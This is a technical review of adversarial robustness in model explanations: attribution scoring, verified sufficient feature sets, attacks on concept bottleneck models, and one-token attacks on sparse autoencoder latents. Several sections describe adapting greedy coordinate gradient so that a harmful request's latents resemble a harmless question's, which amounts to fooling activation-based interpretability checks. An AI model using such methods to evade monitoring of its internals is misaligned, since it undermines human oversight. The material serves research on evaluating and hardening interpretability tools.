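For a linear model, the two values always agree on which of two equal-sized sets is better, but for other models they can conflict. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if income and savings are both above a threshold. Lowering either one reverses the approval, so income and its complement, savings, both have low values. Income is necessary for approval but not sufficient. If the bank instead requires only one of the two and the applicant has both, changing either one alone can't reverse the approval, so income is sufficient but not necessary.

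Like the local Lipschitz estimate, the values also depend on the features' units. Recording feature 1 in units ten times as large would raise its weight to 30 and cut its value from 1.67 to 0.17, making it look far more important than feature 2. Pixels share a scale, so this matters less for images than for loan applications.

### Scoring explanations and searching for better ones

Hsieh and colleagues score an attribution by ranking the features and computing both values for the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45%. They plot each value against the size of the set and report the area under each curve. A good explanation has a small area for its top-ranked features and a large area for the remaining features.

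Computing the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so they use projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly moves the input towards a different label and, after each step, resets any feature outside the permitted set. Each successful attack gives an upper bound on the true minimum. A weak attack therefore overstates both values, making the named features look less important than they are and the remaining features look safer to ignore.

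The same quantity can guide a search for a good set. The simplest search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the chosen value, but it can overlook features that matter only in combination. Greedy-AS, the version that Hsieh and colleagues recommend, tests thousands of random subsets of the remaining features, each together with the features already chosen. It then fits a linear regression that predicts a subset's value from its members, and adds the features with the best coefficients.

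They compared Greedy-AS with existing methods on 100 examples from each dataset. One of those methods, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many reference images.

| Explanation | MNIST, own features (lower is better) | MNIST, complement (higher is better) | ImageNet, own features | ImageNet, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
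| Expected gradients | 91.1 | 93.2 | 48.8 | 26.9 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Random ranking | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |

If the horizontal axis is in percentage points, dividing by 40 gives the average distance. On MNIST, the average distance needed to change the label was about 2.1 when changing only the features that Greedy-AS chose, and 4.8 when changing only random ones.

Greedy-AS ranked first, as expected, because it was designed to optimise these scores. Its lead over the gradient for own features on ImageNet was not statistically significant. The simple greedy search scored 171.6 for own features on MNIST, not much better than random, which suggests that combinations of pixels matter a great deal.

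The gradient did well for a method that researchers usually treat as a baseline. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it benefits from not needing a reference value. Another reason is that, as in the linear example, ranking features by the size of their gradient gives the best possible set of every size for a linear model. A measure based on the nearest label change will therefore tend to favour the gradient wherever the model is close to linear.

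The chosen pixels often include black background. A handwritten 7 would look like a 9 if someone filled in the gap at its upper left, so the black pixels there help explain why the model did not answer "9". The search can also target a particular alternative answer. It highlights that upper-left region when the target is "9", and when the target is "2" it highlights the lower right, where an extra horizontal stroke would turn the 7 into a 2.

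A method can score highly here and still be unstable. In an appendix, Hsieh and colleagues measured how much of the top 20% of pixels could change when the image moved by at most 0.1, with 0 meaning no change. (Their printed formula takes a maximum where it should take a minimum, so it would give 0 for every method.) Greedy-AS scored 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the gradient and 0.20 for expected gradients. Only the random ranking was less stable than Greedy-AS. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this instability to the model's own sensitivity near its decision boundary.

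They also asked 30 people to mark the keywords in short texts that best fitted the correct category. Greedy-AS matched their choices slightly better than other methods did, with a mean average precision of 0.76 against 0.73 for expected gradients and 0.71 for the gradient. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the classifier was only 71% accurate and may have relied on words that people would not choose.

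### Comparison with deletion tests

A deletion test replaces the top-ranked features with a baseline value, such as black, and measures how much of the model's score remains. An insertion test keeps the top-ranked features and replaces the rest. Both assume that the baseline value represents the feature's absence, and that the model's response to the resulting image shows how it used the feature in the original.

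Neither assumption is safe. If a photograph shows a black dog and the baseline is black, replacing the dog's pixels with the baseline leaves the image unchanged, so the test scores those pixels as irrelevant. Hsieh and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a feature already equals the baseline. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have the same problem, because they multiply each score by the feature's distance from a reference value.

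The choice of baseline can greatly change how an explanation ranks. SHAP, which used black as its reference value, had the best deletion score of nine explanations on MNIST when the baseline was black (66, where lower is better). With a white baseline, its score was 648, worse than the 496 for a random ranking. Greedy-AS varied much less, from 252 to 224. Hsieh and colleagues say it stays among the top methods across baselines, although it ranked sixth on deletion with the black baseline.

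They also argue that a set that withstands the worst small perturbation should withstand ordinary replacement as well. This holds only if the replacement is no larger than the perturbation. Blacking out 100 white pixels moves an MNIST image by a distance of 10, several times the distances their search typically needed. The perturbation test measures the distance to the nearest label change, while the replacement test measures the effect of a specific large edit.

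Searching for small changes removes the need for a baseline, but the altered inputs may still not resemble the data the model was built for. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises this objection to several tests that perturb inputs, including this one.

### Proving that a set is sufficient

A failed attack does not prove that a set of features is enough to secure the prediction, so a separate line of research uses verifiers, programs that either prove a property of a network or return a counterexample. (Hadad and colleagues apply such tools to circuits.) A set $S$ is sufficient for a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ if

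$$x'_S = x_S \;\text{ and }\; d(x, x') \leq \epsilon \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

Fixing the features in $S$ guarantees that no perturbation of the other features within the budget $\epsilon$ changes the prediction. Equivalently, the smallest perturbation of the other features that changes the prediction is larger than $\epsilon$.

In the linear example, the set of sufficient features depends on the budget $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1.8$, both features have to be fixed. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, fixing feature 2 is sufficient, because changing the label through the other features takes 1.67, but fixing feature 1 is not. With $\epsilon = 1.2$, either feature is sufficient alone, so there are two equally valid explanations. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, no permitted change affects the label, so the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no features, even though the model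 uses features 1 and 2.

Since the set of all features is always sufficient, researchers look for small sufficient sets. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) looks for the sufficient set of words in a text that minimises a chosen measure, usually the number of words. Earlier work let the other features take any value, which in most texts would force the explanation to include every word. The paper's main approach instead lets each remaining word's embedding, the vector that represents it, move only within the smallest box containing the embeddings of its $k$ nearest words.

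One of the two algorithms builds the set from counterexamples. If changing only "not" and "dreadful" can flip the prediction, every sufficient set must contain at least one of those words. The algorithm picks the lowest-weight set that contains a word from every counterexample found so far and runs a verifier on it. If the check fails, the algorithm adds the new counterexample to the list and tries again.

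La Malfa and colleagues used the method to test Anchors, which looks for a set of features that preserves the prediction with high probability under random changes. For fully connected networks, Anchors had an average precision of 0.996 on film reviews and 0.975 on tweets, so the prediction almost always survived the random changes. Yet only 12.5% and 7.5% of these explanations were provably sufficient. For convolutional networks, the figures were 0% and 5.4%. Random sampling can easily miss a rare failure, as it did for saliency maps. However, the box contains vectors that represent no word, so some of the failures may not correspond to any text a person could write. They add that Anchors was not designed to give such guarantees, and they show how to extend an Anchors explanation by the fewest words that make it sufficient.

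The proofs can also expose bias. If every sufficient set contains at least one protected word, then changing only the protected words can flip the prediction. For example, changing only people's names could flip one classifier's prediction for a review of the film *Frida*.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Finding the smallest set is often too slow for images. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) instead finds a minimal set, from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A smaller set with different features may exist. Confusingly, both papers call their explanations "optimal".

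VeriX starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in order. At each step it uses a verifier to check whether the prediction could change if the next feature varied along with those already freed. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, VeriX frees the feature. Otherwise VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, and the counterexample shows how changing it together with the free features would alter the prediction. One pass is enough because a feature that could not be freed early on cannot be freed later, when more features can vary.

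The order in which VeriX tries to free features affects which explanation it returns. In the linear example with $\epsilon = 1.2$, it would return feature 2 if it tried feature 1 first, and feature 1 if it tried feature 2 first. Wu and colleagues therefore begin with the pixels whose individual removal or reversal affects the model's confidence least. On MNIST this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

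They also report that only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations on MNIST held when they replaced the rest of the image with other pictures 1,000 times. VeriX's explanations are guaranteed to hold, but the comparison is uneven because that guarantee covers only brightness changes of at most 5% per pixel, and replacing the background is a far larger change.

### Larger networks

Finding a minimal set takes about one verification query per feature. Each query is an NP-complete problem, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Even with small networks, VeriX took an average of 175 seconds per MNIST image and 854 seconds per traffic sign.

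*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for each query by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range for each class, guaranteed to contain the original network's score. In the worked example, fixing two of three features puts the predicted class between 46 and 55 and the other class between 15 and 22. The ranges don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. A proof of sufficiency for the smaller network also holds for the original, but a failed proof is inconclusive because the ranges may be too wide. When a proof fails, the method restores some neurons and tries again, and the explanation shrinks as the network grows.

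*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. Testing each feature separately is not enough, because two features that are harmless alone can change the prediction together. Suppose the score in the linear example is 5 and each feature can move by up to 1. Feature 1 can lower the score by 3 and feature 2 by 4, so either can vary safely alone, but together they could lower it by 7 and change the prediction. FAME computes a linear bound on the network and frees as many features as it can while keeping the sum of their worst-case contributions within the margin. It then recomputes the bound and repeats.

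Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX introduced in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). For a convolutional network on traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for VeriX+. For the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger, averaging 333 features against 313 for VeriX+, although Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME's are consistently smaller.

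On still larger networks, the main problem is that verifiers run out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that provably minimal explanations have been feasible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard method, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, found no counterexamples after several hours per image. The method includes every undecided pixel in the explanation, so a pixel may be there only because the verifier timed out.

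One proposal is to separate the features into those the verifier proves safe to vary, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it cannot decide. Later queries let the undecided features vary too, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On one MNIST digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered a small area and suggested a recognisable change of digit, while the standard explanation covered much of the image.

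A counterexample found this way does not prove that a feature is needed. In an illustration with nine features, the standard method proves feature 8 safe to vary when features 6, 7 and 9 are fixed. The new method finds a counterexample for feature 8, but only because it lets the undecided feature 7 vary as well.

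## Defining robustness for sparse autoencoder concepts

The features in the previous section were pixels and words, which anyone can find in the input. An SAE instead explains a text with a set of latents, and researchers have to guess what each latent means. To show that such an explanation is wrong, they need a standard for which concepts the text contains. In a paper published online in May 2025 and at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, Li and colleagues begin by assuming that a correct standard exists.

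### The true concept map

They imagine a function $f_c$ that turns any text $x$ into a vector $c = f_c(x)$ giving the strength of every concept in the text. Ideally, concepts and latents would match almost one to one. Each latent would stand for a single concept, and a few latents would be enough to capture any concept.

Let $d_c$ be a distance between concept vectors and $d_z$ a distance between sets of latents. With $\epsilon$ for a small threshold and $\delta$ for a large one, the match can fail in two ways:

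$$d_c(c_1, c_1') < \epsilon_c \;\text{ but }\; d_z(z_1, z_1') > \delta_z,$$

$$d_c(c_1, c_2) > \delta_c \;\text{ but }\; d_z(z_1, z_2) < \epsilon_z.$$

In the first failure, texts with similar meanings activate different latents. A latent labelled "finance" might be active for "The bank raised its rates" but not for "The bank increased its rates", which means that a latent can miss instances of its concept. In the second failure, texts with different meanings activate similar latents, as when a request for help with fraud activates the same latents as a question about watches. This means that a latent's label is too narrow or wrong.

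### From concepts to tokens

Nobody can compute $f_c$, so nobody can search over true concepts directly. Earlier researchers chose a few concepts in advance and changed the latents in fixed directions. Li and colleagues instead edit the text, which requires no list of concepts and is closer to what a real attacker can do, since users control their prompts but not the model's activations.

They measure the distance between texts, $d_x$, by the smallest number of token edits that turns one text into the other, known as the Levenshtein distance. To connect this to meaning, they assume that the change in meaning per token edit always lies between two positive constants, $L_1$ and $L_2$. For any two different texts $x$ and $x'$,

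$$L_1 \;\leq\; \frac{d_c(f_c(x), f_c(x'))}{d_x(x, x')} \;\leq\; L_2.$$

Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. The right-hand inequality sets an upper limit on change, so a small edit cannot change the meaning much. The left-hand inequality sets a lower limit, which the local Lipschitz estimate did not include, so a large edit must change the meaning.

With this assumption, the two failures become two searches over texts:

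$$\max_{d_x(x_1, x_1') \leq \epsilon_x} d_z(z_1, z_1'),$$

$$\min_{d_x(x_1, x_2) \geq \delta_x} d_z(z_1, z_2).$$

The text $x_1$ is fixed, and the condition under "max" or "min" limits which other texts the search may try. The first search looks for a small edit to a text that changes its latents a lot, and the second looks for a very different text with nearly the same latents. The first search is the general problem from the start of this report, applied to latents but without the side constraint, so it may choose a token that changes what the model does.

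A text produces activations at every token and every layer, so the definition also depends on which token and layer researchers read the latents from. Li and colleagues add "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each text and use the last token's activations at one layer, which they expect to summarise the text's meaning.

### Three choices

Li and colleagues turn these problems into eight kinds of attack by making three choices, each with two options.

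An attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack solves the first problem by moving the latents of $x_1$ as far as possible in any direction. A targeted attack picks an unrelated text $x_2$ and edits $x_1$ so that its latents resemble those of $x_2$:

$$\min_{d_x(x_1, x_1') \leq \epsilon_x} d_z(z_1', z_2).$$

For example, $x_1$ might be a harmful request and $x_2$ a harmless question.

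The attack can also aim at the whole population of latents or at a single one. For a single latent, $d_z$ is 1 if the latent is active on one text and inactive on the other, and 0 otherwise. Targeted and untargeted attacks on one latent differ only in which latent the researchers pick. The targeted tests use latents that are active on just one of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so matching $x_2$ means switching the latent on or off. The untargeted tests use the latents with the highest or lowest activations on $x_1$.

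Finally, the attack can replace one token or append one. A text of $n$ tokens gets $n$ replacement attacks and one appending attack, and Li and colleagues report the average result over all $n + 1$. This average effect is smaller than the maximum in the formula. If attacks at three positions left 20%, 60% and 70% of the original latents in place, the worst case would be 20% but the reported figure would be 50%.

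The solver adapts greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm designed to find prompts that make language models produce harmful output. The overlap between two sets of latents changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The solver therefore uses gradients of a smooth substitute, such as the cosine similarity between the encoder values before $\phi$, to propose tokens. It then runs the model on a sample of the proposals and keeps the one that scores best on the overlap itself.

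With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 15-token text has about 1.6 million permitted neighbours. A researcher could probably find the exact maximum for a handful of texts by trying every neighbour, which is impossible for images. Comparing that maximum with the quicker search's result would show how much the quicker search misses.

### The concept overlap ratio

For attacks on the whole population, Li and colleagues use the concept overlap ratio. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active latents in $z$, the ratio and the distance based on it are

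$$r = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}, \qquad d_z = 1 - r.$$

Suppose $k = 4$ and the top latents for one headline are "retail", "finance", "decline" and "August". For an edited version they are "finance", "August", "sport" and "injury". The sets share two latents, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 and the distance is also 0.5.

Other researchers prefer the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared latents by the number that appear in at least one set. Here it is 2/6, or about 0.33, so the same change looks larger. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it alongside the share of latents that are newly active and the share that have become inactive. These two shares are equal when the sets are the same size, but for many SAEs the number of active latents varies between texts.

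Li and colleagues set $k$ to the number of latents active on $x_2$. They appear to do this even for untargeted attacks, where $x_2$ has no other role. If fewer than $k$ latents are active on $x_1'$, its top $k$ must include some that are tied at zero, and the formula does not specify which of those to count.

The ratio also ignores the size of each activation, so a latent slipping from just above the cutoff to just below it counts as much as the strongest latent dropping out. Such slips are common. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and recorded which latents stopped being active in TopK SAEs. Among latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. The ratio also gives no credit for related concepts, so replacing "sport" with "football" counts as a complete loss.

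A fixed $k$ also causes a problem, because a new latent can enter the set only by pushing out an old one. Suppose $k = 4$ and adding the word "yellow" to a text about a shovel correctly activates a new latent. One of the original four drops out and the ratio falls to 0.75, even though no information about the shovel has been lost. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that TopK SAEs cannot avoid this. They also tested SAEs without a fixed limit, using 200 nouns and adding up to five compatible adjectives to each. Typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents switched off, so the fixed limit is not the only reason that latents drop out.

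Bolik and colleagues also checked whether overlap follows human judgements of meaning. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so we might expect the latents for "robin" to overlap more with those for "bird" than the latents for "penguin" do. Within most categories, the correlation between overlap and human rankings was close to zero. Overlap was better at separating categories, though generally worse than ordinary similarity between the model's activations. It is therefore a reasonable sign of large changes in meaning but a poor measure of the small changes involved in the first problem.

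### Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning

The bi-Lipschitz assumption requires texts to be close in edit distance exactly when they are close in meaning. Adding "not" to "The film was good" reverses the meaning with a single edit, while "The film was great" and "I loved that movie" mean nearly the same thing despite having no words in common.

Suppose $d_c$ runs from 0 to 1, the reversal has a distance of 0.8, and the paraphrase has a distance of 0.04. The reversal requires $L_2$ to be at least 0.8. The paraphrase is four edits away from the original, so $L_1$ can be at most 0.01. The assumption then allows a one-token edit to change the meaning by anything from 0.01 to 0.8, which is a very weak constraint. If two different texts had the same meaning, $L_1$ would have to be zero, which the assumption rules out. The two failures would also no longer be well defined, because Li and colleagues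 write each $z$ as a function of $c$, which requires every concept vector to belong to only one text.

They justify the assumption by observing that small edits typically change meaning only slightly. But an attack searches for exceptions, and these are easy to produce. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words, with human judgements of whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain identical words but describe opposite journeys.

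When a small edit changes a sentence's meaning, the latent activations should change too. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) searches for latents that are more active on negated sentences than on affirmative ones. If an SAE has a latent for negation, adding "not" should activate it, but an untargeted attack would count this correct response as fragility.

One of Li and colleagues' examples has a similar problem. They changed the business headline "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August", which raised its overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27.1% to 61.3%. "Defenses" is more likely than "sales" to appear on a sports page, so part of the increase may be correct. One word seems unlikely to justify all of it, but the score doesn't show how much of the increase is correct.

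The same difficulty arises for images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance aligned if, for any image, every image with the same true label is closer to it than every image with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance and an example of each class, you could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Similarly, a distance that tracked the meaning of texts exactly would make the unknown concept map largely unnecessary. Li and colleagues need only an approximate match, so this result does not rule out their approach, but it suggests that no simple distance will fix the problem.

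Whether an edit changes the input's meaning also matters to anyone who tries to make SAEs robust. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits. One classifier was certified to have 87% accuracy on the original labels when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. On images they altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time, because its robustness made it keep the old label. Similarly, an SAE trained to keep the same latents after every one-token edit would have to keep them even when the edit inserts "not" and reverses a sentence's meaning.

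Paraphrases offer a more direct way to hold meaning fixed. Huang and colleagues use them to measure feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on one text stays active on a paraphrase:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\, z_i(x) > 0}\; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\left[z_i(x') > 0\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{Para}(x)$ is a distribution over paraphrases of $x$. For an SAE with 12,288 latents on GPT-2, average sensitivity was 0.956 for common latents (active at least half the time) but only 0.585 for rare ones (active 0.5% to 5% of the time). Huang and colleagues warn that sensitivity is "not a semantic oracle", since a rare latent may correctly detect a particular word that the paraphrase removes. Sensitivity is also an average, so it would not reveal a single paraphrase that an attacker could exploit.

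### The targeted problem is not equivalent to the general one

The second general problem is to find a very different text with nearly the same latents. Li and colleagues' targeted problem covers only some of the texts that the general problem allows, though they state that the two are equivalent.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 12 edits apart and the attack may make one edit to $x_1$. By the triangle inequality, every candidate $x_1'$ is at least 11 edits from $x_2$. Each candidate is therefore a permitted answer to the general problem, with $x_2$ as the fixed text and $\delta_x = 11$. But the general problem also permits every other text at least 11 edits from $x_2$, including texts that have nothing to do with $x_1$. The minimum over a smaller set can never be lower than the minimum over the full set:

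$$\min_{d_x(x_1, x_1') \leq 1} d_z(z_1', z_2) \;\geq\; \min_{d_x(x, x_2) \geq 11} d_z(z, z_2).$$

The targeted problem therefore gives an upper bound on the general minimum. If the best edit of $x_1$ reaches a distance of 0.45, some unrelated text might still reach 0.1. A successful targeted attack shows that two very different texts can share latents, but such a pair may exist even if the attack fails.

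The restriction makes the targeted problem a better test than the general problem, to which it is supposed to be equivalent. The general problem permits a long paraphrase of $x_2$ that shares none of its tokens. A perfect SAE would give the paraphrase the same latents as $x_2$, so the minimum would be zero and the SAE would get the worst possible score. The targeted problem largely avoids this because $x_1$ comes from a different category of text than $x_2$, and a person can check that the two are unrelated. It relies on edit distance only to keep $x_1'$ close in meaning to $x_1$.

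### What human labels add

Some models predict concepts that people have labelled, so researchers do not need to imagine a true concept map. In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts a score for each concept in the input, such as a bird's wing colour, and a second part predicts the final answer from those scores. Sinha and Zhang (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that people tend to trust models with labelled concepts more than those that learn concepts without labels, but that labelling every concept is expensive.

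Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked these models by solving the general problem with its side constraint. They changed the concepts as much as possible while limiting the change to each pixel and keeping the predicted answer fixed. In their medical example, the attack sharply raises the score for bone spurs in a knee X-ray without changing the predicted severity of the disease. A doctor who believed the explanation might treat a problem the patient does not have.

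An erasure attack removes a concept that the model had detected, an introduction attack adds one that was absent, and a confounding attack does both. Sinha and colleagues tested 500 images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits with 12 concepts, birds with 112, and knee X-rays with 10. They compared models trained with both parts at once to models trained with the concept part first. They also tried defending the models by training them on images altered to cause concept errors.

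| Attack and dataset | Joint training | Concepts first | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, digits | 67% | 44% | 18% |
| Erasure, birds | 66% | 56% | 23% |
| Erasure, knee X-rays | 62% | 54% | 1% |
| Confounding, digits (Jaccard index) | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Confounding, birds (Jaccard index) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The erasure figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. For X-rays, whose concepts are graded, an attack succeeded if it changed a score by more than 2. An ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4% of concepts, so the results depend on optimising the attack to change the explanation.

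Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, because the concepts can pick up spurious correlations with the final answer. The table supports this, but the confounding attack on X-rays does not, because it changed the average concept score by 1.06 when the concept part was trained first and by 0.57 after joint training.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies the reverse problem by looking for the smallest change to the concept scores that changes the answer. This resembles Hsieh and colleagues' search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but it changes concepts instead of pixels. If the second part of the model is linear, the distance to a rival answer is the current answer's lead over that rival divided by the length of the difference between the two answers' weight vectors. For example, a lead of 2.3 and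 a difference of length 5 give a distance of 0.46, which happens to equal the average that Sridhar reports for an undefended model of 15 bird species. Because the scores are explicit, the search can work directly on concepts, which Li and colleagues could not do. However, it may find a combination of scores that no real image produces.

Sridhar claims in the abstract that a new training method raised the distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. In the detailed results, however, accuracy at that distance fell from 72.2% to 61.6%, and the setting that kept accuracy at 70.2% had a distance of 14.3. A distance over 4,200 also cannot be the smallest change between valid sets of scores that changes the classifier's answer. The model has 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so no two sets are more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart, and a classifier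 that recognises more than one species must change its answer within that distance. Sridhar also describes the work as the first systematic study of concept-level attacks on these models, but Sinha and colleagues had published theirs more than three years earlier.

Human labels let an evaluator check whether an explanation was right before the attack. Sinha and colleagues left out images for which the model got the answer wrong. For digits and birds, they also left out images for which it got 60% or fewer of the concepts right. Li and colleagues cannot make this check, so they must treat the latents of the original text as the reference. If an SAE missed the concept of fraud in a text and a small edit made it appear, their score would fall even though the explanation had improved.

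Labels also help after the attack. If an imperceptible change to a photograph makes the model predict a red wing instead of a black one, the original label shows that the new explanation is wrong. The defence needs the same labels to identify which altered images cause concept errors. Without labels, a defence for an SAE could only penalise changes in the latents, including those that should happen.

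Li and colleagues use labels for one concept per dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect that concept in the model's activations, then check whether the probe still detects it after the attack. This can show that the model still represents the prompt as harmful, but not that the edit left every other concept in the text unchanged, and the overlap ratio covers all of them.

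A labelled concept can still be wrong or poorly grounded. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of an image containing a concept, and concept bottleneck models continued to give scores for it. But the researchers could detect this only because they knew which concept each score was supposed to represent and where it appeared in the image.

An SAE latent gets its label only after training, but researchers can test the label by writing new texts that match it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) does this with generated text. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts. The labels of those 82 latents describe the known examples well but are poor predictors of when the latents will be active, even on texts that weren't chosen adversarially.

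## What the attacks on sparse autoencoders found

Li and colleagues attacked SAEs for three language models: Google's Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, and Meta's Llama3-8B. The Llama SAE uses TopK, and the Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its encoder value exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. The SAEs have about 16,000 to 131,000 latents.

Each of the four datasets supplied texts to edit and unrelated texts to use as targets.

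| Dataset | Text to edit | Target text | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | Harmless questions | 10 to 20 |
| AG News | Business headlines | Sports headlines | 5 to 10 |
| SST2 | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 10 to 20 |
| Art & Science | Sentences on art and the humanities | Sentences on science and technology | 20 to 30 |

For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, they chose 200 pairs of texts whose latents overlapped by less than 30% before the attack (35% for Gemma2-2B). An attack can only make two texts look alike if their latents differ at the start. This selection slightly favours the attack, because pairs whose overlap is low partly by chance will tend to overlap more after any edit. It also means that different SAEs were tested on different pairs, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them.

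### How far one token moved the latents

Changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text in the targeted attacks. In the untargeted attacks, it cut the overlap with the original text to between about 20% and 30%. The pairs of unrelated texts had a similar overlap before any attack, so by this measure an edited headline was no closer to its original than to a headline about something else.

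For attacks on single latents, Li and colleagues picked five latents per text. They could manipulate over 60% of these, and about 90% when trying to switch them off. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), gives separate success rates for 10 latents per text on an Art & Science dataset. The ranges below cover appending and replacing tokens.

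| Attack on a single latent | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, switching on | 56–59% | 61–63% |
| Targeted, switching off | 86–91% | 82–85% |
| Untargeted, switching on | 0% | 0% |
| Untargeted, switching off | 23–34% | 31–33% |

The targeted attacks had an advantage over the untargeted ones, because each latent was known to be active on one text of the pair and inactive on the other. This was not guaranteed in the untargeted attacks, and a few latents are active on almost every text.

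The untargeted attacks failed to switch on any latents. Li and colleagues attribute this to dead latents, which no input activates, but their choice of latents could also explain it. They chose those with the lowest values, which are the furthest from becoming active on the given text. Bolik and colleagues distinguish inactive latents with encoder values near zero from those with strongly negative values, which they interpret as suppression by the model. For example, a headline about a bank might strongly suppress a cricket latent that a match report would activate. Checking the failed latents on a large collection of texts would show which are dead.

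The paper concludes more broadly that an attacker has a high chance of manipulating any latent that represents a meaningful concept. That conclusion is too strong if many of the latents the attacks failed to manipulate are meaningful.

### Should the latents have changed?

Some of the new latents in an attacked text may be correct, as with the business headline in which "defenses" replaced "sales".

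An untargeted attack changed "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" to "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", which left only 23.8% of the original latents in place. The edit removes the retailer's name and adds the name of a component that programmers use to build iPhone apps, so latents for shops should switch off and latents for programming should switch on. Losing three-quarters of the latents seems excessive, since the headline still reports a disappointing profit, but the right figure can't be determined without the true concept map.

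The successful attacks repeatedly put names from computer code into the text. One put "adaptiveStyles" into a film review, and another put "setImageBitmap" into a sentence about philosophical scepticism. Such names have little to do with films or philosophy, so a search that rewards any change in the latents will tend to find them. If the new latents represent programming, the SAE is describing the edited text correctly.

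The same problem affects targeted attacks. In the earlier version's example, the attack made a sentence about Islamic architecture resemble one about self-driving vehicles by appending "UAV AMC algorithms", so the longer text does mention drones and algorithms.

Attacks on single latents are easier to judge when the latent has a clear label. Li and colleagues took some latents from Neuronpedia, a public website that describes what latents respond to. One responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell", and was active at "hurled" in a sentence about a man who hurled a radio against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence switched the latent off. This is better evidence of fragility than the headlines, because the edit does not change the word the latent is supposed to detect. However, they give only a few such examples and no success rate.

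An attack on the headline "Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent" is harder to interpret. Replacing "Percent" with "Explanation" moved one latent from 8th place to 3,006th. If the latent represents percentages, it should switch off when "Percent" is removed.

One way to estimate fragility better would be to sort the changed latents by their labels. New latents whose labels describe the inserted token, and lost latents whose labels describe the removed one, would count as correct changes. The estimate would use only the remaining changes, although the labels can be wrong.

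### Replacing words with synonyms

As a baseline without an attacker, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one token replaced by a synonym. On average, 66.2% to 73.4% of the original latents remained, depending on the model and SAE. Losing about 30% of the latents to a synonym is a serious weakness if every latent is supposed to stand for a concept in the text.

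The synonyms did not switch any of the individually selected latents on or off. The latents chosen for switching off were the most active on the original text, so the losses must have come mainly from weaker latents. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the latents that drop out under paraphrase are those near the cutoff. Someone who reads only the strongest few latents would probably see little change after a synonym swap.

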